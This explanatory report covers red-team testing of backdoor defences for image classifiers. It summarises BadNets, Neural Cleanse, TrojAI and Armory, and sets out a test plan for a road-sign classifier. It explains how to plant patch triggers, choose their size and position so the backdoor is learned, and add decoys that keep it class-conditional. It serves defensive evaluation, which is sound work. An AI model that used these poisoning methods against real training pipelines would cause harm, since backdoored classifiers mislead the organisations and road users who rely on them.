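# Testing backdoor defences with simple patch triggers

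## What a patch backdoor is and what a defence pipeline checks

A backdoor, sometimes called a trojan, is a behaviour that someone has trained into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In image models the best-known kind is the patch backdoor, whose trigger is a small fixed pattern, such as a coloured square, that replaces the pixels in one region of the picture. The model behaves normally unless the patch is present, in which case it gives a wrong answer that the attacker chose in advance.

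Defenders can check the training data, the training process, the finished model and the images it receives in use. This sequence of checks is a defence pipeline. To test a pipeline, a red team (a group that plays the attacker on the defender's behalf) can plant a patch backdoor and see which checks detect it.

### How a classifier picks up a backdoor

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. It takes the pixels of a picture and outputs a probability for each class, such as stop sign, speed limit or warning sign. The class with the highest probability is its answer. To train the classifier, the trainer supplies many images with their correct labels. A loss function measures how far the model's answers are from those labels, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Afterwards the trainer measures accuracy on a validation set,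 which consists of labelled images not used in training.

This training procedure adjusts the weights to reflect features that predict a label, whether or not they are good reasons for it. A model can learn to label an image "speed limit" because it contains a yellow square, just as it can learn to label one "stop" because it contains a red octagon. The square may be easier to learn because it hardly varies, while real signs look different as light and distance change.

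In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) turned this into an attack, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists as the first of its kind. They were worried about outsourced training. Training a large network took weeks on many processors, so users sent the job to a cloud provider or downloaded a model somebody else had trained, then checked its accuracy on their own validation images. A dishonest trainer could stamp a pattern on copies of some training images, change the labels of those copies to the target class (the wrong class that the backdoor is to produce), and train the network on the mixture. The user's validation images don't carry the pattern, so the accuracy check doesn't test the planted behaviour.

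The first test used handwritten digits stamped with a single bright pixel or a small bright pattern in the bottom right corner, which had been confirmed to be dark in every ordinary image. The single-pixel test covered all 90 pairings of a source class (the digit's true class) with a different target class (the planted answer). The backdoored networks' error rate on ordinary digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained network. On stamped digits, they failed to give the planted answer at most 0.09% of the time.

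### The traffic-sign experiment

The better-known test used 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes, and a network that first locates a sign and then classifies it. Gu and colleagues made three triggers: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. They trained a separate network for each trigger, using data in which every poisoned stop sign had the label "speed limit".

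| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered stop signs read as speed limits | not reported | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |
| Accuracy on clean signs, average | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Clean stop signs | 89.7% | 87.8% | 88.4% | 89.9% |
| Clean speed-limit signs | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Clean warning signs | 91.0% | 93.3% | 91.4% | 93.1% |

All three backdoors worked on more than 90% of stop signs. Gu and colleagues base their claim of stealth on average accuracy, which barely changed for the square and flower and fell by about three points for the bomb. The averages support that claim, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the target class, fell by between 3.6 and 12 points. A buyer who compared the bomb network class by class with a network without a backdoor would have had reason to be suspicious, but buyers who outsource training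 usually have no such network for comparison.

A sticker can also confuse a model that has no backdoor. In a companion experiment, where the yellow square was meant to cause any wrong answer, the average accuracy of a network without a backdoor fell from 90.0% on clean signs to 82.0% on signs with the square. The backdoored network's accuracy on signs with the square was 1.3%. The backdoor's effect is the difference between 82.0% and 1.3%, which could not have been measured without testing the network that had no backdoor.

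The team also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. This is only one photograph, but it shows that a trigger pasted in digitally can also work as a physical sticker. The backdoor also survived, in weakened form, when they retrained the later layers of a backdoored US network on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs and 61.6% of those with the trigger. A Swedish network built from a US network without the backdoor lost only 2.5 percentage points of accuracy when the same trigger was added.

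### The trigger as a formula, and three measures

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, an early defence paper, give a general form for stamping a trigger on an image:

$$x' = (1 - m)\,x + m\,t$$

Here *x* is the original image and *x′* is the triggered one. The pattern *t* is an image of the same size, and the mask *m* assigns each pixel position a number from 0 to 1. The formula applies to each pixel separately. The pattern replaces the original where *m* is 1, and the original stays unchanged where *m* is 0. For example, if a dark pixel has brightness 60, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and the pattern is white, the pixel becomes 255 with *m* = 1. With *m* = 0.2 it becomes 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 255 = 99, slightly lighter than before.

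The mask *m* for a patch trigger contains only 0s and 1s. In their traffic-sign test, Wang and colleagues put a white 4 × 4 pixel square in the bottom right corner of 32 × 32 pixel images, so *m* was 1 at 16 positions and 0 at the other 1,008. Fainter triggers use fractional mask values.

The formula specifies how the image changes but not which label it gets. BadNets is a dirty-label attack, meaning that the poisoned examples have false labels. Clean-label attacks keep the true labels but typically require more poisoned examples, according to NIST.

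Three quantities describe the result.

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carry the trigger, so 50 triggered images in a training set of 1,000 make a rate of 5%. If stamped copies are added and the originals kept, as Gu and colleagues did, the rate depends on whether the denominator includes the copies. For example, 100 copies added to 1,000 originals are 10% of the old set but 9.1% of the new one. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, found that 1% and 5% were the most common rates.

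The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. If the model classifies 188 of 200 triggered stop signs as speed limits, the ASR is 94%. The test images should exclude any that already belong to the target class. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), gives a formula that uses the whole test set. Read literally, this formula would give a clean model an ASR of about 10% on a test set of ten equally sized classes, because a tenth of the images belong to the target class and classifying them correctly would count as a successful attack.

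Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without a trigger, so a model that labels 965 of 1,000 clean images correctly scores 96.5%. The figure is most useful when compared with that of a matching model trained without poisoned data. Wang and colleagues trained such a model for each of their four tasks, using the same settings and clean data. Their backdoored traffic-sign model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.40% and a clean accuracy of 96.51%, compared with 96.83% for the clean model. The largest drop in clean accuracy across the four tasks was 2.62 percentage points, in a face-recognition model.

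### Where a defence can act

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of attacks and defences, sorts defences by when they act. Before training, a defender can screen the dataset and discard examples that look poisoned. During training, the defender can alter the procedure so that an untrustworthy dataset still yields a clean model. After training, the defender can inspect the model for a backdoor and try to remove it. While the model is in use, a filter can examine each incoming image and reject it or try to recover the right answer despite the trigger.

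Few defenders can act at all four points. A company that downloads a finished model may have no training data to screen, and one that trains on its own data through a closed commercial service cannot inspect the resulting model's internals. Research has concentrated on the later points. Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed work after training and 33% work during it, while pre-training defences are rare. Their review uses only three stages and counts filters on live inputs as post-training, so the 60% covers two of the four points above.

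TrojAI, a research programme launched in 2019 by the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, similarly concentrated on finished models, because organisations often acquire them from outside and can see little or none of the training data. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), still recommends that organisations combine careful data sourcing, checks on where a model came from, run-time filtering and continuous monitoring rather than rely on any single safeguard. To test such a pipeline from end to end, a red team has to start with poisoned data, because supplying a finished backdoored model tests only the later checks.

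### Backdoors and adversarial examples

A small change to an image can also cause errors in a model that nobody has tampered with. To make such an image, called an adversarial example, an attacker searches for a change that makes a finished network give a wrong answer. Gu and colleagues describe these inputs as bugs in non-malicious models. They cite a case close to their own, in which another group designed stickers that made a normally trained network misread stop signs. That group had to find patterns to which the network was already vulnerable, whereas a backdoor attacker can choose any pattern and train the vulnerability in. NIST distinguishes the two attacks by timing and access. Adversarial examples are used at deployment, after the model is complete, while a backdoor attack requires control over both the training data and later inputs.

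Backdoors and adversarial weaknesses differ in origin, since a person puts a backdoor into a network, while an adversarial weakness is there without anyone planting it. Wang and colleagues offer another test, which is that an adversarial change works on one image and a trigger works on any. This is too simple, because researchers had already found universal adversarial perturbations, single changes that fool a network on many different images. Gu and colleagues mention them.

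It is hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether a trigger was planted. Reese and colleagues report that when a detector finds a patch that strongly changes a model's answers, the patch may be a planted trigger or a weakness that nobody planted. The TrojAI test team therefore tried to build models that were highly accurate and reasonably resistant to adversarial examples, so that planted triggers would be easier to distinguish. False alarms remained a major problem throughout the programme, and many of them were ordinary classification errors. A test therefore has to use the record of how each model was made to decide which ones count as backdoored, and a red team that built the models has that record.

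### Why testers begin with a patch

A model with a patch backdoor can serve as a positive control for a defence pipeline. A positive control is a sample known to contain what a test is meant to detect. For example, a laboratory that tests drinking water for a bacterium also tests a vial with the bacterium added. If the vial tests negative, the method or the equipment is at fault, and the negative results on the drinking water cannot be trusted.

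Patch triggers are practical for testing defences. They are easy to make, since poisoning an example only requires overwriting a few pixels and changing a label. They are also repeatable. Wu and colleagues class the BadNets trigger as static, meaning it is the same for every image, and their collection of 20 attacks and 32 defences includes only methods that others could easily implement and reproduce. The tester also knows which training images carry the patch, where it sits and which class it produces, so every check in the pipeline can be scored against a known answer. TrojAI applied the same principle to 19,264 models for image, language and other tasks, roughly half of which contained trojans.

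A control test with a simple patch trigger is informative mainly when the defence fails it. Any defence should be expected to catch a plain visible square, and Abad and colleagues rightly complain that the field relies too heavily on old, conspicuous attacks of this type. But the easy case is still worth running, because in their own experiments one data-screening method based on clustering left the BadNets attack with an ASR of 93.8%.

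The control also needs checking, because poisoning the data does not guarantee a backdoor in the model. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark for models that take in images and text and answer in text, includes a test in which the trigger should make the model refuse to answer. With about 1% of the training data poisoned, the BadNets patch succeeded 0.0% of the time on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 5.2% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Text triggers at the same rate almost always succeeded. If a tester ran a pipeline on that LLaVA model and its patch-poisoned training data, a data screen that found nothing would have missed the poisoning, but a model inspection that found no working backdoor would be correct. A careless tester would count both as misses. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), a defence paper that still includes a BadNets patch among its six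 test attacks, addresses this by starting at a poisoning rate of 10% and raising it wherever the ASR is too low.

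## Choosing the question, the access and the rules of the exercise

An imaginary company trains a classifier to recognise 43 kinds of road sign. The training set has 40,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, including 1,600 stop signs. The task closely resembles GTSRB, a public collection of German road signs. An outside contractor supplies 4,000 of the images and their labels, including 800 of the stop signs. The company screens its training data, inspects each finished model and filters the images the model receives in use. Its managers want to know whether these defences work against backdoors.

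### Turning the question into a claim

A red team can only test a claim that some results would contradict, such as "When a data supplier plants a visible patch backdoor in our 43-class classifier, version 2 of our model inspector, with its alarm set at a score of 0.7, flags at least 90% of the backdoored models and at most 5% of the clean ones." If the inspector flags only 70% of the backdoored models, this claim is false. The claim "our defences work" is too vague to test, because almost any result would fit it, including that 70%.

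The model type and trigger family belong in the claim because detectors often fail outside the conditions their makers tuned them for. Reese and colleagues found that many TrojAI detectors still worked on new model architectures and source datasets but were extremely sensitive to training settings, such as the learning rate, and to the characteristics of the trigger. The claim also includes the version number because the test results may not apply once the makers change the tool.

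The company also has to write down the cut-off, here 0.7, before anyone sees the test scores. Anyone who chooses it afterwards can pick the one that gives the better-looking result. Suppose the inspector gives three backdoored models scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three clean models scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. A cut-off of 0.7 catches two of the backdoors with no false alarms, while 0.35 catches all three but flags one clean model.

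The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the check examines. A company that inspects 40 clean models a year at a 5% false-alarm rate will investigate about two of them needlessly. If a data screen has the same rate and 400 of the 40,000 training images carry a trigger, it will flag about 1,980 clean images, nearly five times the number of poisoned ones. A training safeguard may raise no alarms, since it is meant to stop the model from learning the backdoor. A claim about a safeguard should therefore set a limit on the remaining attack success rate (ASR).

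### Where the red team gets in

NIST classifies attackers partly by what they control: training data, its labels, the model's parameters, the learning algorithm's source code, or the inputs at test time. Some attackers can only send queries. A backdoor attacker usually controls training data and test inputs, but can also attack through the source code, particularly when a company outsources its training. The role the red team assumes determines which of these kinds of access it gets and what the company can still check.

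| Red team acts as | It controls | The company can still check |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Its own images and their labels | Training data, training process, model, live images |
| Outside trainer | The training process and any data added to it | The data it sent out, the returned model, live images |
| Model supplier | The model and everything behind it | The model and live images |

All of these routes appear in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from MITRE, a US non-profit. According to MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, poisoned data can arrive through the supply chain or after an attacker gains access to the system. MITRE's *Data* adds outside labelling services as a target. An attacker who can change only labels cannot stamp a patch on an image, but could use an object that some images already contain as the trigger. MITRE's *Poison AI Model* covers attackers who train a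 model on poisoned data or alter its weights directly. A company might download such a model from a sharing site. Reese and colleagues point out that an attacker can upload a backdoored copy of a well-known model to such a site under a similar name.

The entry point also determines what poisoning rate is realistic. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) observe in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* that most earlier work assumed rates of 5% or less, because an outsider who changes more of the data risks alerting the model's builder. A malicious builder doesn't face that risk and could poison all of the data. Their experiments concern language models, but the argument is about access, so it applies equally to road signs.

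The imaginary contractor could poison only the images it delivers, which make up 10% of the training set. If the red team may change 400 images, that is 1% of the whole set but 10% of the delivery, so detecting the poison is much easier than the 1% rate suggests if the defender screens each supplier's images separately.

### What the defenders may know

NIST also sorts attackers by knowledge, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing about the system, to white-box attackers, who know everything about it. The rules must also set how much the defenders know. Das and colleagues assume a defender who suspects a backdoor but knows nothing about the trigger, which is a sensible default. If the company's staff knew that the trigger was a yellow square in the lower right corner, they could write a rule that looks for yellow squares, and the exercise would test only that rule. They can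 reasonably know that the trigger is a visible patch, since the claim covers only that kind of trigger, but not its colour, its position or the classes it affects.

The share of backdoored models can leak information too. In TrojAI, about half the models were backdoored. A team that knows this can rank the models by suspicion and flag the top half without deciding what score justifies an alarm. A company checking one new model can't do this because it has no list to rank. The referee should therefore keep the share secret and have the software score each model separately.

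### One check or the whole chain

IARPA's *TrojAI* programme focused on the finished model, according to its programme page. Testing only that stage makes a failure easy to locate, but it leaves out the earlier checks and the people who would have to act on an alarm.

*AI Integrity*, a report by the think tank IAPS, recommends several layers of defence, as the TrojAI final report does. *AI Integrity* also calls for government-led exercises in which private security companies try to poison frontier models, the most advanced AI systems.

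Testing a whole chain complicates the scoring. If the data screen removes the stamped images, the model never learns the backdoor and the inspector has nothing to find. The company can therefore run the pipeline twice, first with the checks only recording alarms and then with the checks acting on them. False alarms also add up. Two independent checks that each flag 5% of clean cases will together flag 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, and three will flag 14.3%.

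The chain includes the people who receive the alarms. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing pages that passed uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, or about 2%. Analysts working through such a queue may start approving cases without checking them carefully, and a test of the software alone would not detect this. A drill can measure whether staff stop a release and how long they take. They should know that a drill will happen during a certain period, but not which alarms belong to it.

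### Separate roles, and how TrojAI kept its tests blind

The US cybersecurity agency CISA treats AI red teaming as one part of ordinary software testing. Its *AI Red Teaming* defines red teaming as a third-party evaluation of safety and security. Independence matters because people who build both the attack and the defence can unintentionally tailor each to the other.

In the company's exercise, the red team builds the backdoored and clean models and gives the referee a key showing which are which. The referee renames the files at random, runs the defenders' software and opens the key only when the scores are final. The defenders never see the key. The referee also settles disputes, such as whether a model that failed to learn its backdoor should count as a miss.

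TrojAI divided the work slightly differently. Contracted research teams wrote the detectors, while the evaluators built the models and ran the tests, acting as both red team and referee. Combining these roles probably did little harm, since the evaluators had no detector of their own in the contest. A company whose red team reports to the head of defence would have more reason to appoint a separate referee.

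For most detection rounds, the evaluators divided the models into three sets. They published a training set, which the research teams used to develop their detectors, and withheld a test set and a holdout set. Each team submitted its detector as a container, a single file that packages a program with all the software it needs. NIST ran the container on the hidden models inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with no access to the internet or the local network. The results went on a public leaderboard. A separate server held a few of the public models so teams could find software faults without using the hidden ones.

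The evaluators considered sending the test models to the teams but decided against it. The programme's aim was to develop automatic tools, and researchers who had the models could have intervened manually or even solved cases themselves. Running everything remotely had a drawback, because researchers often write code expecting to be there to supervise it.

Hidden models can still leak information through the scores. Teams could submit about every 12 hours, and a team that adjusts its detector after each score can gradually overfit it to the test set. The evaluators used the holdout set to check for this overfitting.

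In the fourth round, three early submissions from one team did very well on the public models and poorly on both hidden sets, the test set and the holdout set. The team's next version did worse on the public models, better on the hidden ones, and passed the round. In the cases that Reese and colleagues show, detectors often did better on the public models than on the hidden ones, but not significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set. The teams had therefore overfitted to the public models and not to the leaderboard. If a company allows unlimited retries on a few dozen models, teams may well overfit to the leaderboard too.

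Later rounds gave the teams fewer practice models. The image round of June 2020 had 1,000 public models and 100 in each hidden set. An image round in September 2022 had 288 public models and 216 in each hidden set, and a language-model round in October 2024 had 11 public models and 136 hidden ones. Some rounds provided only one clean and one poisoned model. The evaluators wanted to encourage detectors that work when examples are scarce, and most teams adapted their methods. A company's claim should therefore include the number of practice models the defenders had, since success with 1,000 is weak evidence that a defender would succeed with two.

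### Armory's threat models

Armory is a public testbed for attacks and defences that came out of a programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency. The motive, according to DARPA's *GARD* page, was that defences tended to work only against particular attacks, and researchers often measured robustness in simple ways that might have little to do with security. Armory instead uses scenarios. A typical entry in Armory's *Scenarios* sets out the task, dataset, baseline model, attacker's objective, operating environment, metrics and baseline defences, which is most of what a test plan needs.

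Armory's *Poisoning*, last updated in October 2022, describes four threat models that apply to image classifiers.

| Threat model | Labels of poisoned images | Change to training images | Trigger needed in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label backdoor | False | Visible trigger | Yes |
| Clean-label backdoor | True | Visible trigger and faint changes | Yes |
| Sleeper Agent | True | Faint changes only | Yes |
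| Witches' Brew | True | Faint changes only | No |

The road-sign contractor supplies its own labels, so the dirty-label model fits. If the company's employees labelled the images, a clean-label model would be more realistic. Witches' Brew makes the model misclassify a few images chosen in advance and uses no trigger, so it is not a backdoor in this report's sense.

Armory's two pages describe the clean-label attack differently. In *Poisoning*, the attacker adds the trigger to training images from the target class, while in *Scenarios* the attacker adds it to images from the source class. The first version makes more sense, because an image that keeps its true label can link the trigger to the target class only if it belongs to that class. A test plan should specify which class's images the red team may alter.

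It should also say what any percentage is a percentage of. In Armory's dirty-label settings, the poisoned fraction is a fraction of the source class. For Witches' Brew, it is a fraction of the entire dataset, with the number of poisoned images capped at the size of the target class. With the company's data, "1%" would mean 16 stop signs under the first definition and up to 400 images under the second.

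Armory also provides baselines for comparison, including a run with no poison. Its "perfect filter" is given labels showing which training examples are poisoned and removes exactly those. No real defence could do this, so the result shows the most a data screen could achieve. A random filter provides a low baseline, and a screen that does no better is merely shrinking the dataset.

Official guidance is less specific. NIST's taxonomy and ATLAS describe attacks and countermeasures, but an organisation has to choose its own pass mark. NIST is also developing "control overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI, in a project since renamed Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) covers using and fine-tuning predictive models, which include road-sign classifiers. It assumes the organisation already has NIST's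 standard controls for moderate-impact systems. According to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026), the agency expected to issue the draft for predictive AI that summer and finalise its guidance by 2027.

### Keeping the poison inside the exercise

A poisoned dataset that leaks from a test could do the same damage as one that an attacker releases on purpose (the technique MITRE ATLAS calls *Publish Poisoned Datasets*). The company should therefore run the exercise in a copy of its pipeline, with no route from the copy to the systems that train and release real models.

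OWASP, a software-security non-profit, recommends in *Development-time threats* keeping training data, test data and model parameters in separate areas, open only to people who work with them. *mitre atlas course of action*, a copy of ATLAS countermeasures hosted by CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident-response centre, also lists access controls on model registries, the internal catalogues from which companies deploy their models.

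Every file also needs a warning label and a recorded hash. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and for practical purposes it changes whenever the file does. Marking the backdoored files "poisoned" would undo the blinding, so the simplest solution is to label every file "test material, do not deploy" and let only the referee hold the list of which ones are backdoored. The registry should block the hashes of all the test models, since blocking only the backdoored ones would also identify them.

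A hash identifies only exact copies of a file. Cropping an image or retraining a model creates a new file with a new hash, but the backdoor may survive. The backdoor in Gu and colleagues' US traffic-sign network partly survived retraining on Swedish signs. The ban on deployment has to cover any model derived from the test material, so the team must record which files each new file was made from.

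When the exercise ends, the red team deletes the poisoned data and models, including backups and temporary copies. A second person then searches the company's storage for the recorded hashes and signs off the result. The key, the hashes and the scores stay on file so that others can check the conclusions. TrojAI instead published many of its models as a research benchmark, and publication makes clear labelling even more important.

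### The test plan for the road-sign classifier

The red team, the defenders and the referee sign this page before the red team poisons any data. A "trial" means one training set and the model trained on it.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The data screen or the model inspector raises an alarm in at least 90% of backdoored trials and at most 10% of clean ones |
| Separate claim | The run-time filter rejects at least 90% of triggered images and at most 1% of clean ones |
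| System | 43 classes, 32 × 32 pixel colour inputs, 40,000 training images, trained from scratch |
| Entry point | Data supplier who delivers 4,000 labelled images |
| Red team's limits | One visible patch per backdoored trial, within an agreed size; false labels allowed; at most 400 altered images, which is 1% of the training set |
| Planned error | Stop signs read as one speed-limit class |
| Defenders know | The system, the trigger family, and the answers to 20 practice trials; they may train more clean models themselves |
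| Defenders do not know | The patch's appearance or position, the classes involved, or the share of backdoored trials |
| Hidden trials | 100 for testing, with up to three submissions; 100 held out for one final run, which decides the main claim |
| Cut-offs | Defenders give them to the referee with each submission and cannot change them afterwards |
| Running the checks | Containers without network access; first recording alarms only, then acting on them |
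| Comparisons | No poison, random filter, perfect filter |
| Staff drill | Alarms from ten trials, spread over a month; staff should stop each backdoored release within one working day |
| Failed backdoors | The referee removes them from the main count, using a rule fixed in advance, and reports how many there were |
| Containment | Copy of the pipeline, named users only, identical warning labels, recorded hashes, no deployment of test models or anything derived from them |
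| Closing | Red team deletes the data and models within 30 days; a second person verifies it |

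## Setting limits for a visible trigger

The road-sign test plan allows one visible patch per backdoored trial, "within an agreed size". The two sides still have to agree on that size, where the patch goes, what it looks like and which signs it affects. If the red team decided these things as it went along, it could cover a quarter of the sign with a white square that hardly any defence would miss, or change four grey pixels, which might not give the model a backdoor at all. Neither result would help the company much.

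### Size

A limit on patch size in pixels means little without the size of the image that the network receives. A patch of 3 × 3 pixels covers 9 of the 1,024 pixels in a 32 × 32 image, or 0.88%. In a 224 × 224 image, a common input size for larger networks, the same patch covers only 0.018%. Since 224 is seven times 32, keeping the share at 0.88% takes a patch seven times as wide, or 21 × 21 pixels.

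Percentages can mislead too, because sources measure them against different things. The 3 × 3 patch takes up 0.88% of the small image's area but 9.4% of its width. *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Trigger Characteristics in Image Classification* (Abad, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives sizes as shares of width and height, so its largest patch, at 8%, covers only 0.64% of the area. NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, which describes TrojAI's first image round, sets two trigger sizes, about 6% and about 20% of the sign's area. NIST's *image-classification-aug2020*, on the second round, gives a range of 2% to 25% of the image. But some signs in that round filled only 20% of the background, too little to fit a patch covering 25% of the image, so NIST probably meant a share of the sign there as well.

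Patch size strongly affects whether a model learns the backdoor. Abad and colleagues trained 10,800 backdoored models with different patch sizes, positions, colours and poisoning rates, and found that size mattered more than the poisoning rate. With 1% of the training images poisoned, widening a black patch from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised one network's ASR from 40% to more than 90%. But they retrained only the last layers of most of their networks, and concluded that backdoors are easier to plant in a network trained from scratch. The company trains from scratch, so its red team may be able to use a smaller patch.

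### Position and appearance

A model can learn where a patch is as well as what it looks like. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) placed a 3 × 3 black-and-grey square in one corner of 32 × 32 pixel photographs. At test time, moving the square by two or three pixels cut the ASR from 100% to below 50%. Darkening its grey pixels also weakened the backdoor, but brightening them made no difference.

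In *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2019) found that shifting a visible patch by a single row or column severely reduced the attack's success rate. They object to testing defences with a patch that always sits in the same spot, partly because of this fragility and partly because a simple check of pixel values at each position could expose the poisoned images. These weaknesses are tolerable in a positive control, which is meant to be an easy case. But the tester has to use the same position in training and testing, or a trigger that failed because it moved could be mistaken for a successful defence.

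No position or colour works best everywhere. In the tests by Abad and colleagues, small patches did worse in the middle of the image than in the corners on two datasets, and on a third they worked only in the middle. Black patches in the corners of handwritten digit images had little effect, because those corners are already black. The company's plan should therefore require the patch to contrast with whatever it covers.

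A trigger needs enough pixels to show its shape and texture. NIST used polygons with 3 to 12 sides, in random colours, on 224 × 224 pixel inputs. Reese and colleagues report that the TrojAI test team later added texture to make triggers harder to reconstruct. A nine-pixel patch is too small to show a twelve-sided polygon, so the company can use plain squares. The patch should also be fully opaque, with a mask value *m* of 1, because a half-transparent square would test a different kind of trigger.

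The plan also has to specify whether the patch goes on the sign or in the background. TrojAI's early image rounds pasted artificial signs onto street scenes, and the trigger could go on either. A patch on the sign moves with it, as a sticker would, while a patch in the corner of every image is more like dirt on the lens. The company chooses the sign because an attacker who wants to fool a passing car could easily put a sticker on a stop sign.

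All these limits favour some defences over others. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (Veldanda and Garg, 2020) criticises many defences for assuming that the trigger is small, in one piece, and sends every class to the same target. Neural Cleanse, the defence by Wang and colleagues, tries to reconstruct the trigger from a trained model and then retrain the model to ignore it. It cut the ASR of a Post-it trigger on German road signs from 99.8% to 12.4%. In a different image task, it left the ASR of a trigger made of two separate shapes at 99.8%, even after the testers supplied the target class. A good result with the company's small opaque square would therefore not support claims about triggers made of separate shapes.

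### What the trigger may do

A patch can affect every class or only some, and its effect can depend on further conditions. TrojAI, by Reese and colleagues, describes the main types, which are shown here with road-sign examples.

| Type | Example | Patched images the model should still classify correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Global | The patch turns any sign into "50 km/h" | None |
| Class-conditional | The patch turns only stop signs into "50 km/h" | All other signs |
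| Spatial-conditional | The patch works only at the lower left of the sign | Signs with the patch elsewhere |
| Colour-conditional | The patch works in red but not in blue | Signs with a blue patch |
| Several triggers | A red patch turns "stop" into "50 km/h"; a blue one turns "yield" into "80 km/h" | Signs with the wrong patch for their class |

In the August 2020 round, triggers attacked one class, two classes or all of them. *Round4 Is Now Live* (TrojAI, 2020) announced the first round with several triggers in one model and with conditions on when they work. Some models eventually carried four triggers. One source class could also have two target classes if each had a different patch, so a red polygon could lead to one wrong answer and a blue polygon to another.

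The company's planned error, stop signs read as one speed limit, calls for a class-conditional trigger.

### Why some patched images keep their correct labels

Suppose the red team patches a few hundred stop signs and labels them all "50 km/h". Every patched image in the training set now has that label, so the rule "a patch means 50 km/h" fits the data as well as "a patch on a stop sign means 50 km/h", and it is simpler. If the model learns the simpler rule, the patch will affect yield signs and warning signs too. Xiang and colleagues call this "collateral damage" and note that it can happen even when the attacker specifies a single source class.

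The TrojAI test team therefore also stamped the patch on images from other classes and left their labels correct. A patched yield sign labelled "yield" contradicts the simpler rule, so the model has to consider both the patch and the sign. These correctly labelled images act as decoys. For a spatial-conditional or colour-conditional trigger, the decoys are signs with the patch in the wrong place or the wrong colour.

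Without decoys, a tester might credit a detector with finding a class-conditional backdoor when the model contained a global one. A detector that searches for a patch affecting every class could find a global backdoor but miss a class-conditional one. Xiang and colleagues argue that a strong defence shouldn't assume any particular number of source classes.

Decoys count towards the 400 images that the company's red team may alter. The team makes four decoys from each of the 41 classes other than "stop" and the target, 164 in total, which leaves 236 images for stop signs. It excludes the target class because a patched "50 km/h" sign with its correct label would support the simpler rule. If the data screen flags a decoy, the referee should count it as a correct detection, because the red team altered the image even though the label is correct.

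### Physical objects as triggers

Wenger, Passananti and colleagues tested wearable objects as triggers in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*. They photographed ten volunteers indoors and outdoors with seven everyday objects, collecting 2,670 pictures with an object and 535 without. They then trained face-recognition networks on a mixture of pictures. For the main results, a quarter of the pictures in the mixture showed one object and were all labelled with the same false name. The table gives the ASR for one of the three network types and the share of backdoored models in which Neural Cleanse found a backdoor.

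| Object | ASR | Backdoored models detected |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 60% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 10% |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99% | 0% |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99% | 0% |
| White tape | 98% | 30% |
| Bandana | 98% | 0% |
| Clip-on earrings | 69% | not tested |

The earrings failed because they hang beside the face. Digitally moving them onto the face raised the ASR to 99%. Moving the sunglasses off the face lowered their ASR from 99% to 81%, and moving the bandana off lowered its ASR from 98% to 72%. The networks made little use of anything beside the face, and a sticker on the pole might likewise have little effect on a road-sign classifier.

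Real objects appear at different angles, at different distances and in different lighting from one photograph to the next. Most of these triggers worked anyway, probably because the training photographs varied in the same ways and the team also shifted and rotated them during training. Li and colleagues, by contrast, had trained with a square that never moved. Blur, compression and noise did little to weaken the two larger triggers, the sunglasses and the bandana, even where they reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs. For some smaller objects, ASR fell along with accuracy.

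The physical triggers needed a high poisoning rate, between 15% and 25%. But the training set held only about 430 clean photographs, so even a 25% rate required only about 140 poisoned ones.

Wenger and colleagues found that defences did badly against physical objects used as triggers. Two data screens caught 41% to 54% of the poisoned photographs, and one of them wrongly flagged 58% to 74% of the clean ones. A run-time filter caught 11% to 41% of the triggered inputs. The researchers suggest that a network's internal response to a real object overlaps with its response to ordinary faces, while its response to a digital pattern stands out. But they tested the defences only against physical objects, so the tiny dataset and the high poisoning rate may explain part of the failure.

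Wenger and colleagues digitally pasted sunglasses and bandanas onto training photographs, then tested the networks on people wearing real ones. The real objects triggered the backdoor about as well as the pasted ones. The experiment covered only two objects, both on faces, but it suggests that the road-sign team can save money by stamping its training images digitally and still learn something from photographs of a printed sticker.

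### Visible to whom?

A person can notice a patch without finding it suspicious. Armory's German road-sign scenario assumes that a human at most passively monitors the classifier. It allows changes that aren't obvious at a quick glance and "perceptible but non-suspicious triggers". A sticky note on a stop sign would fit the second description.

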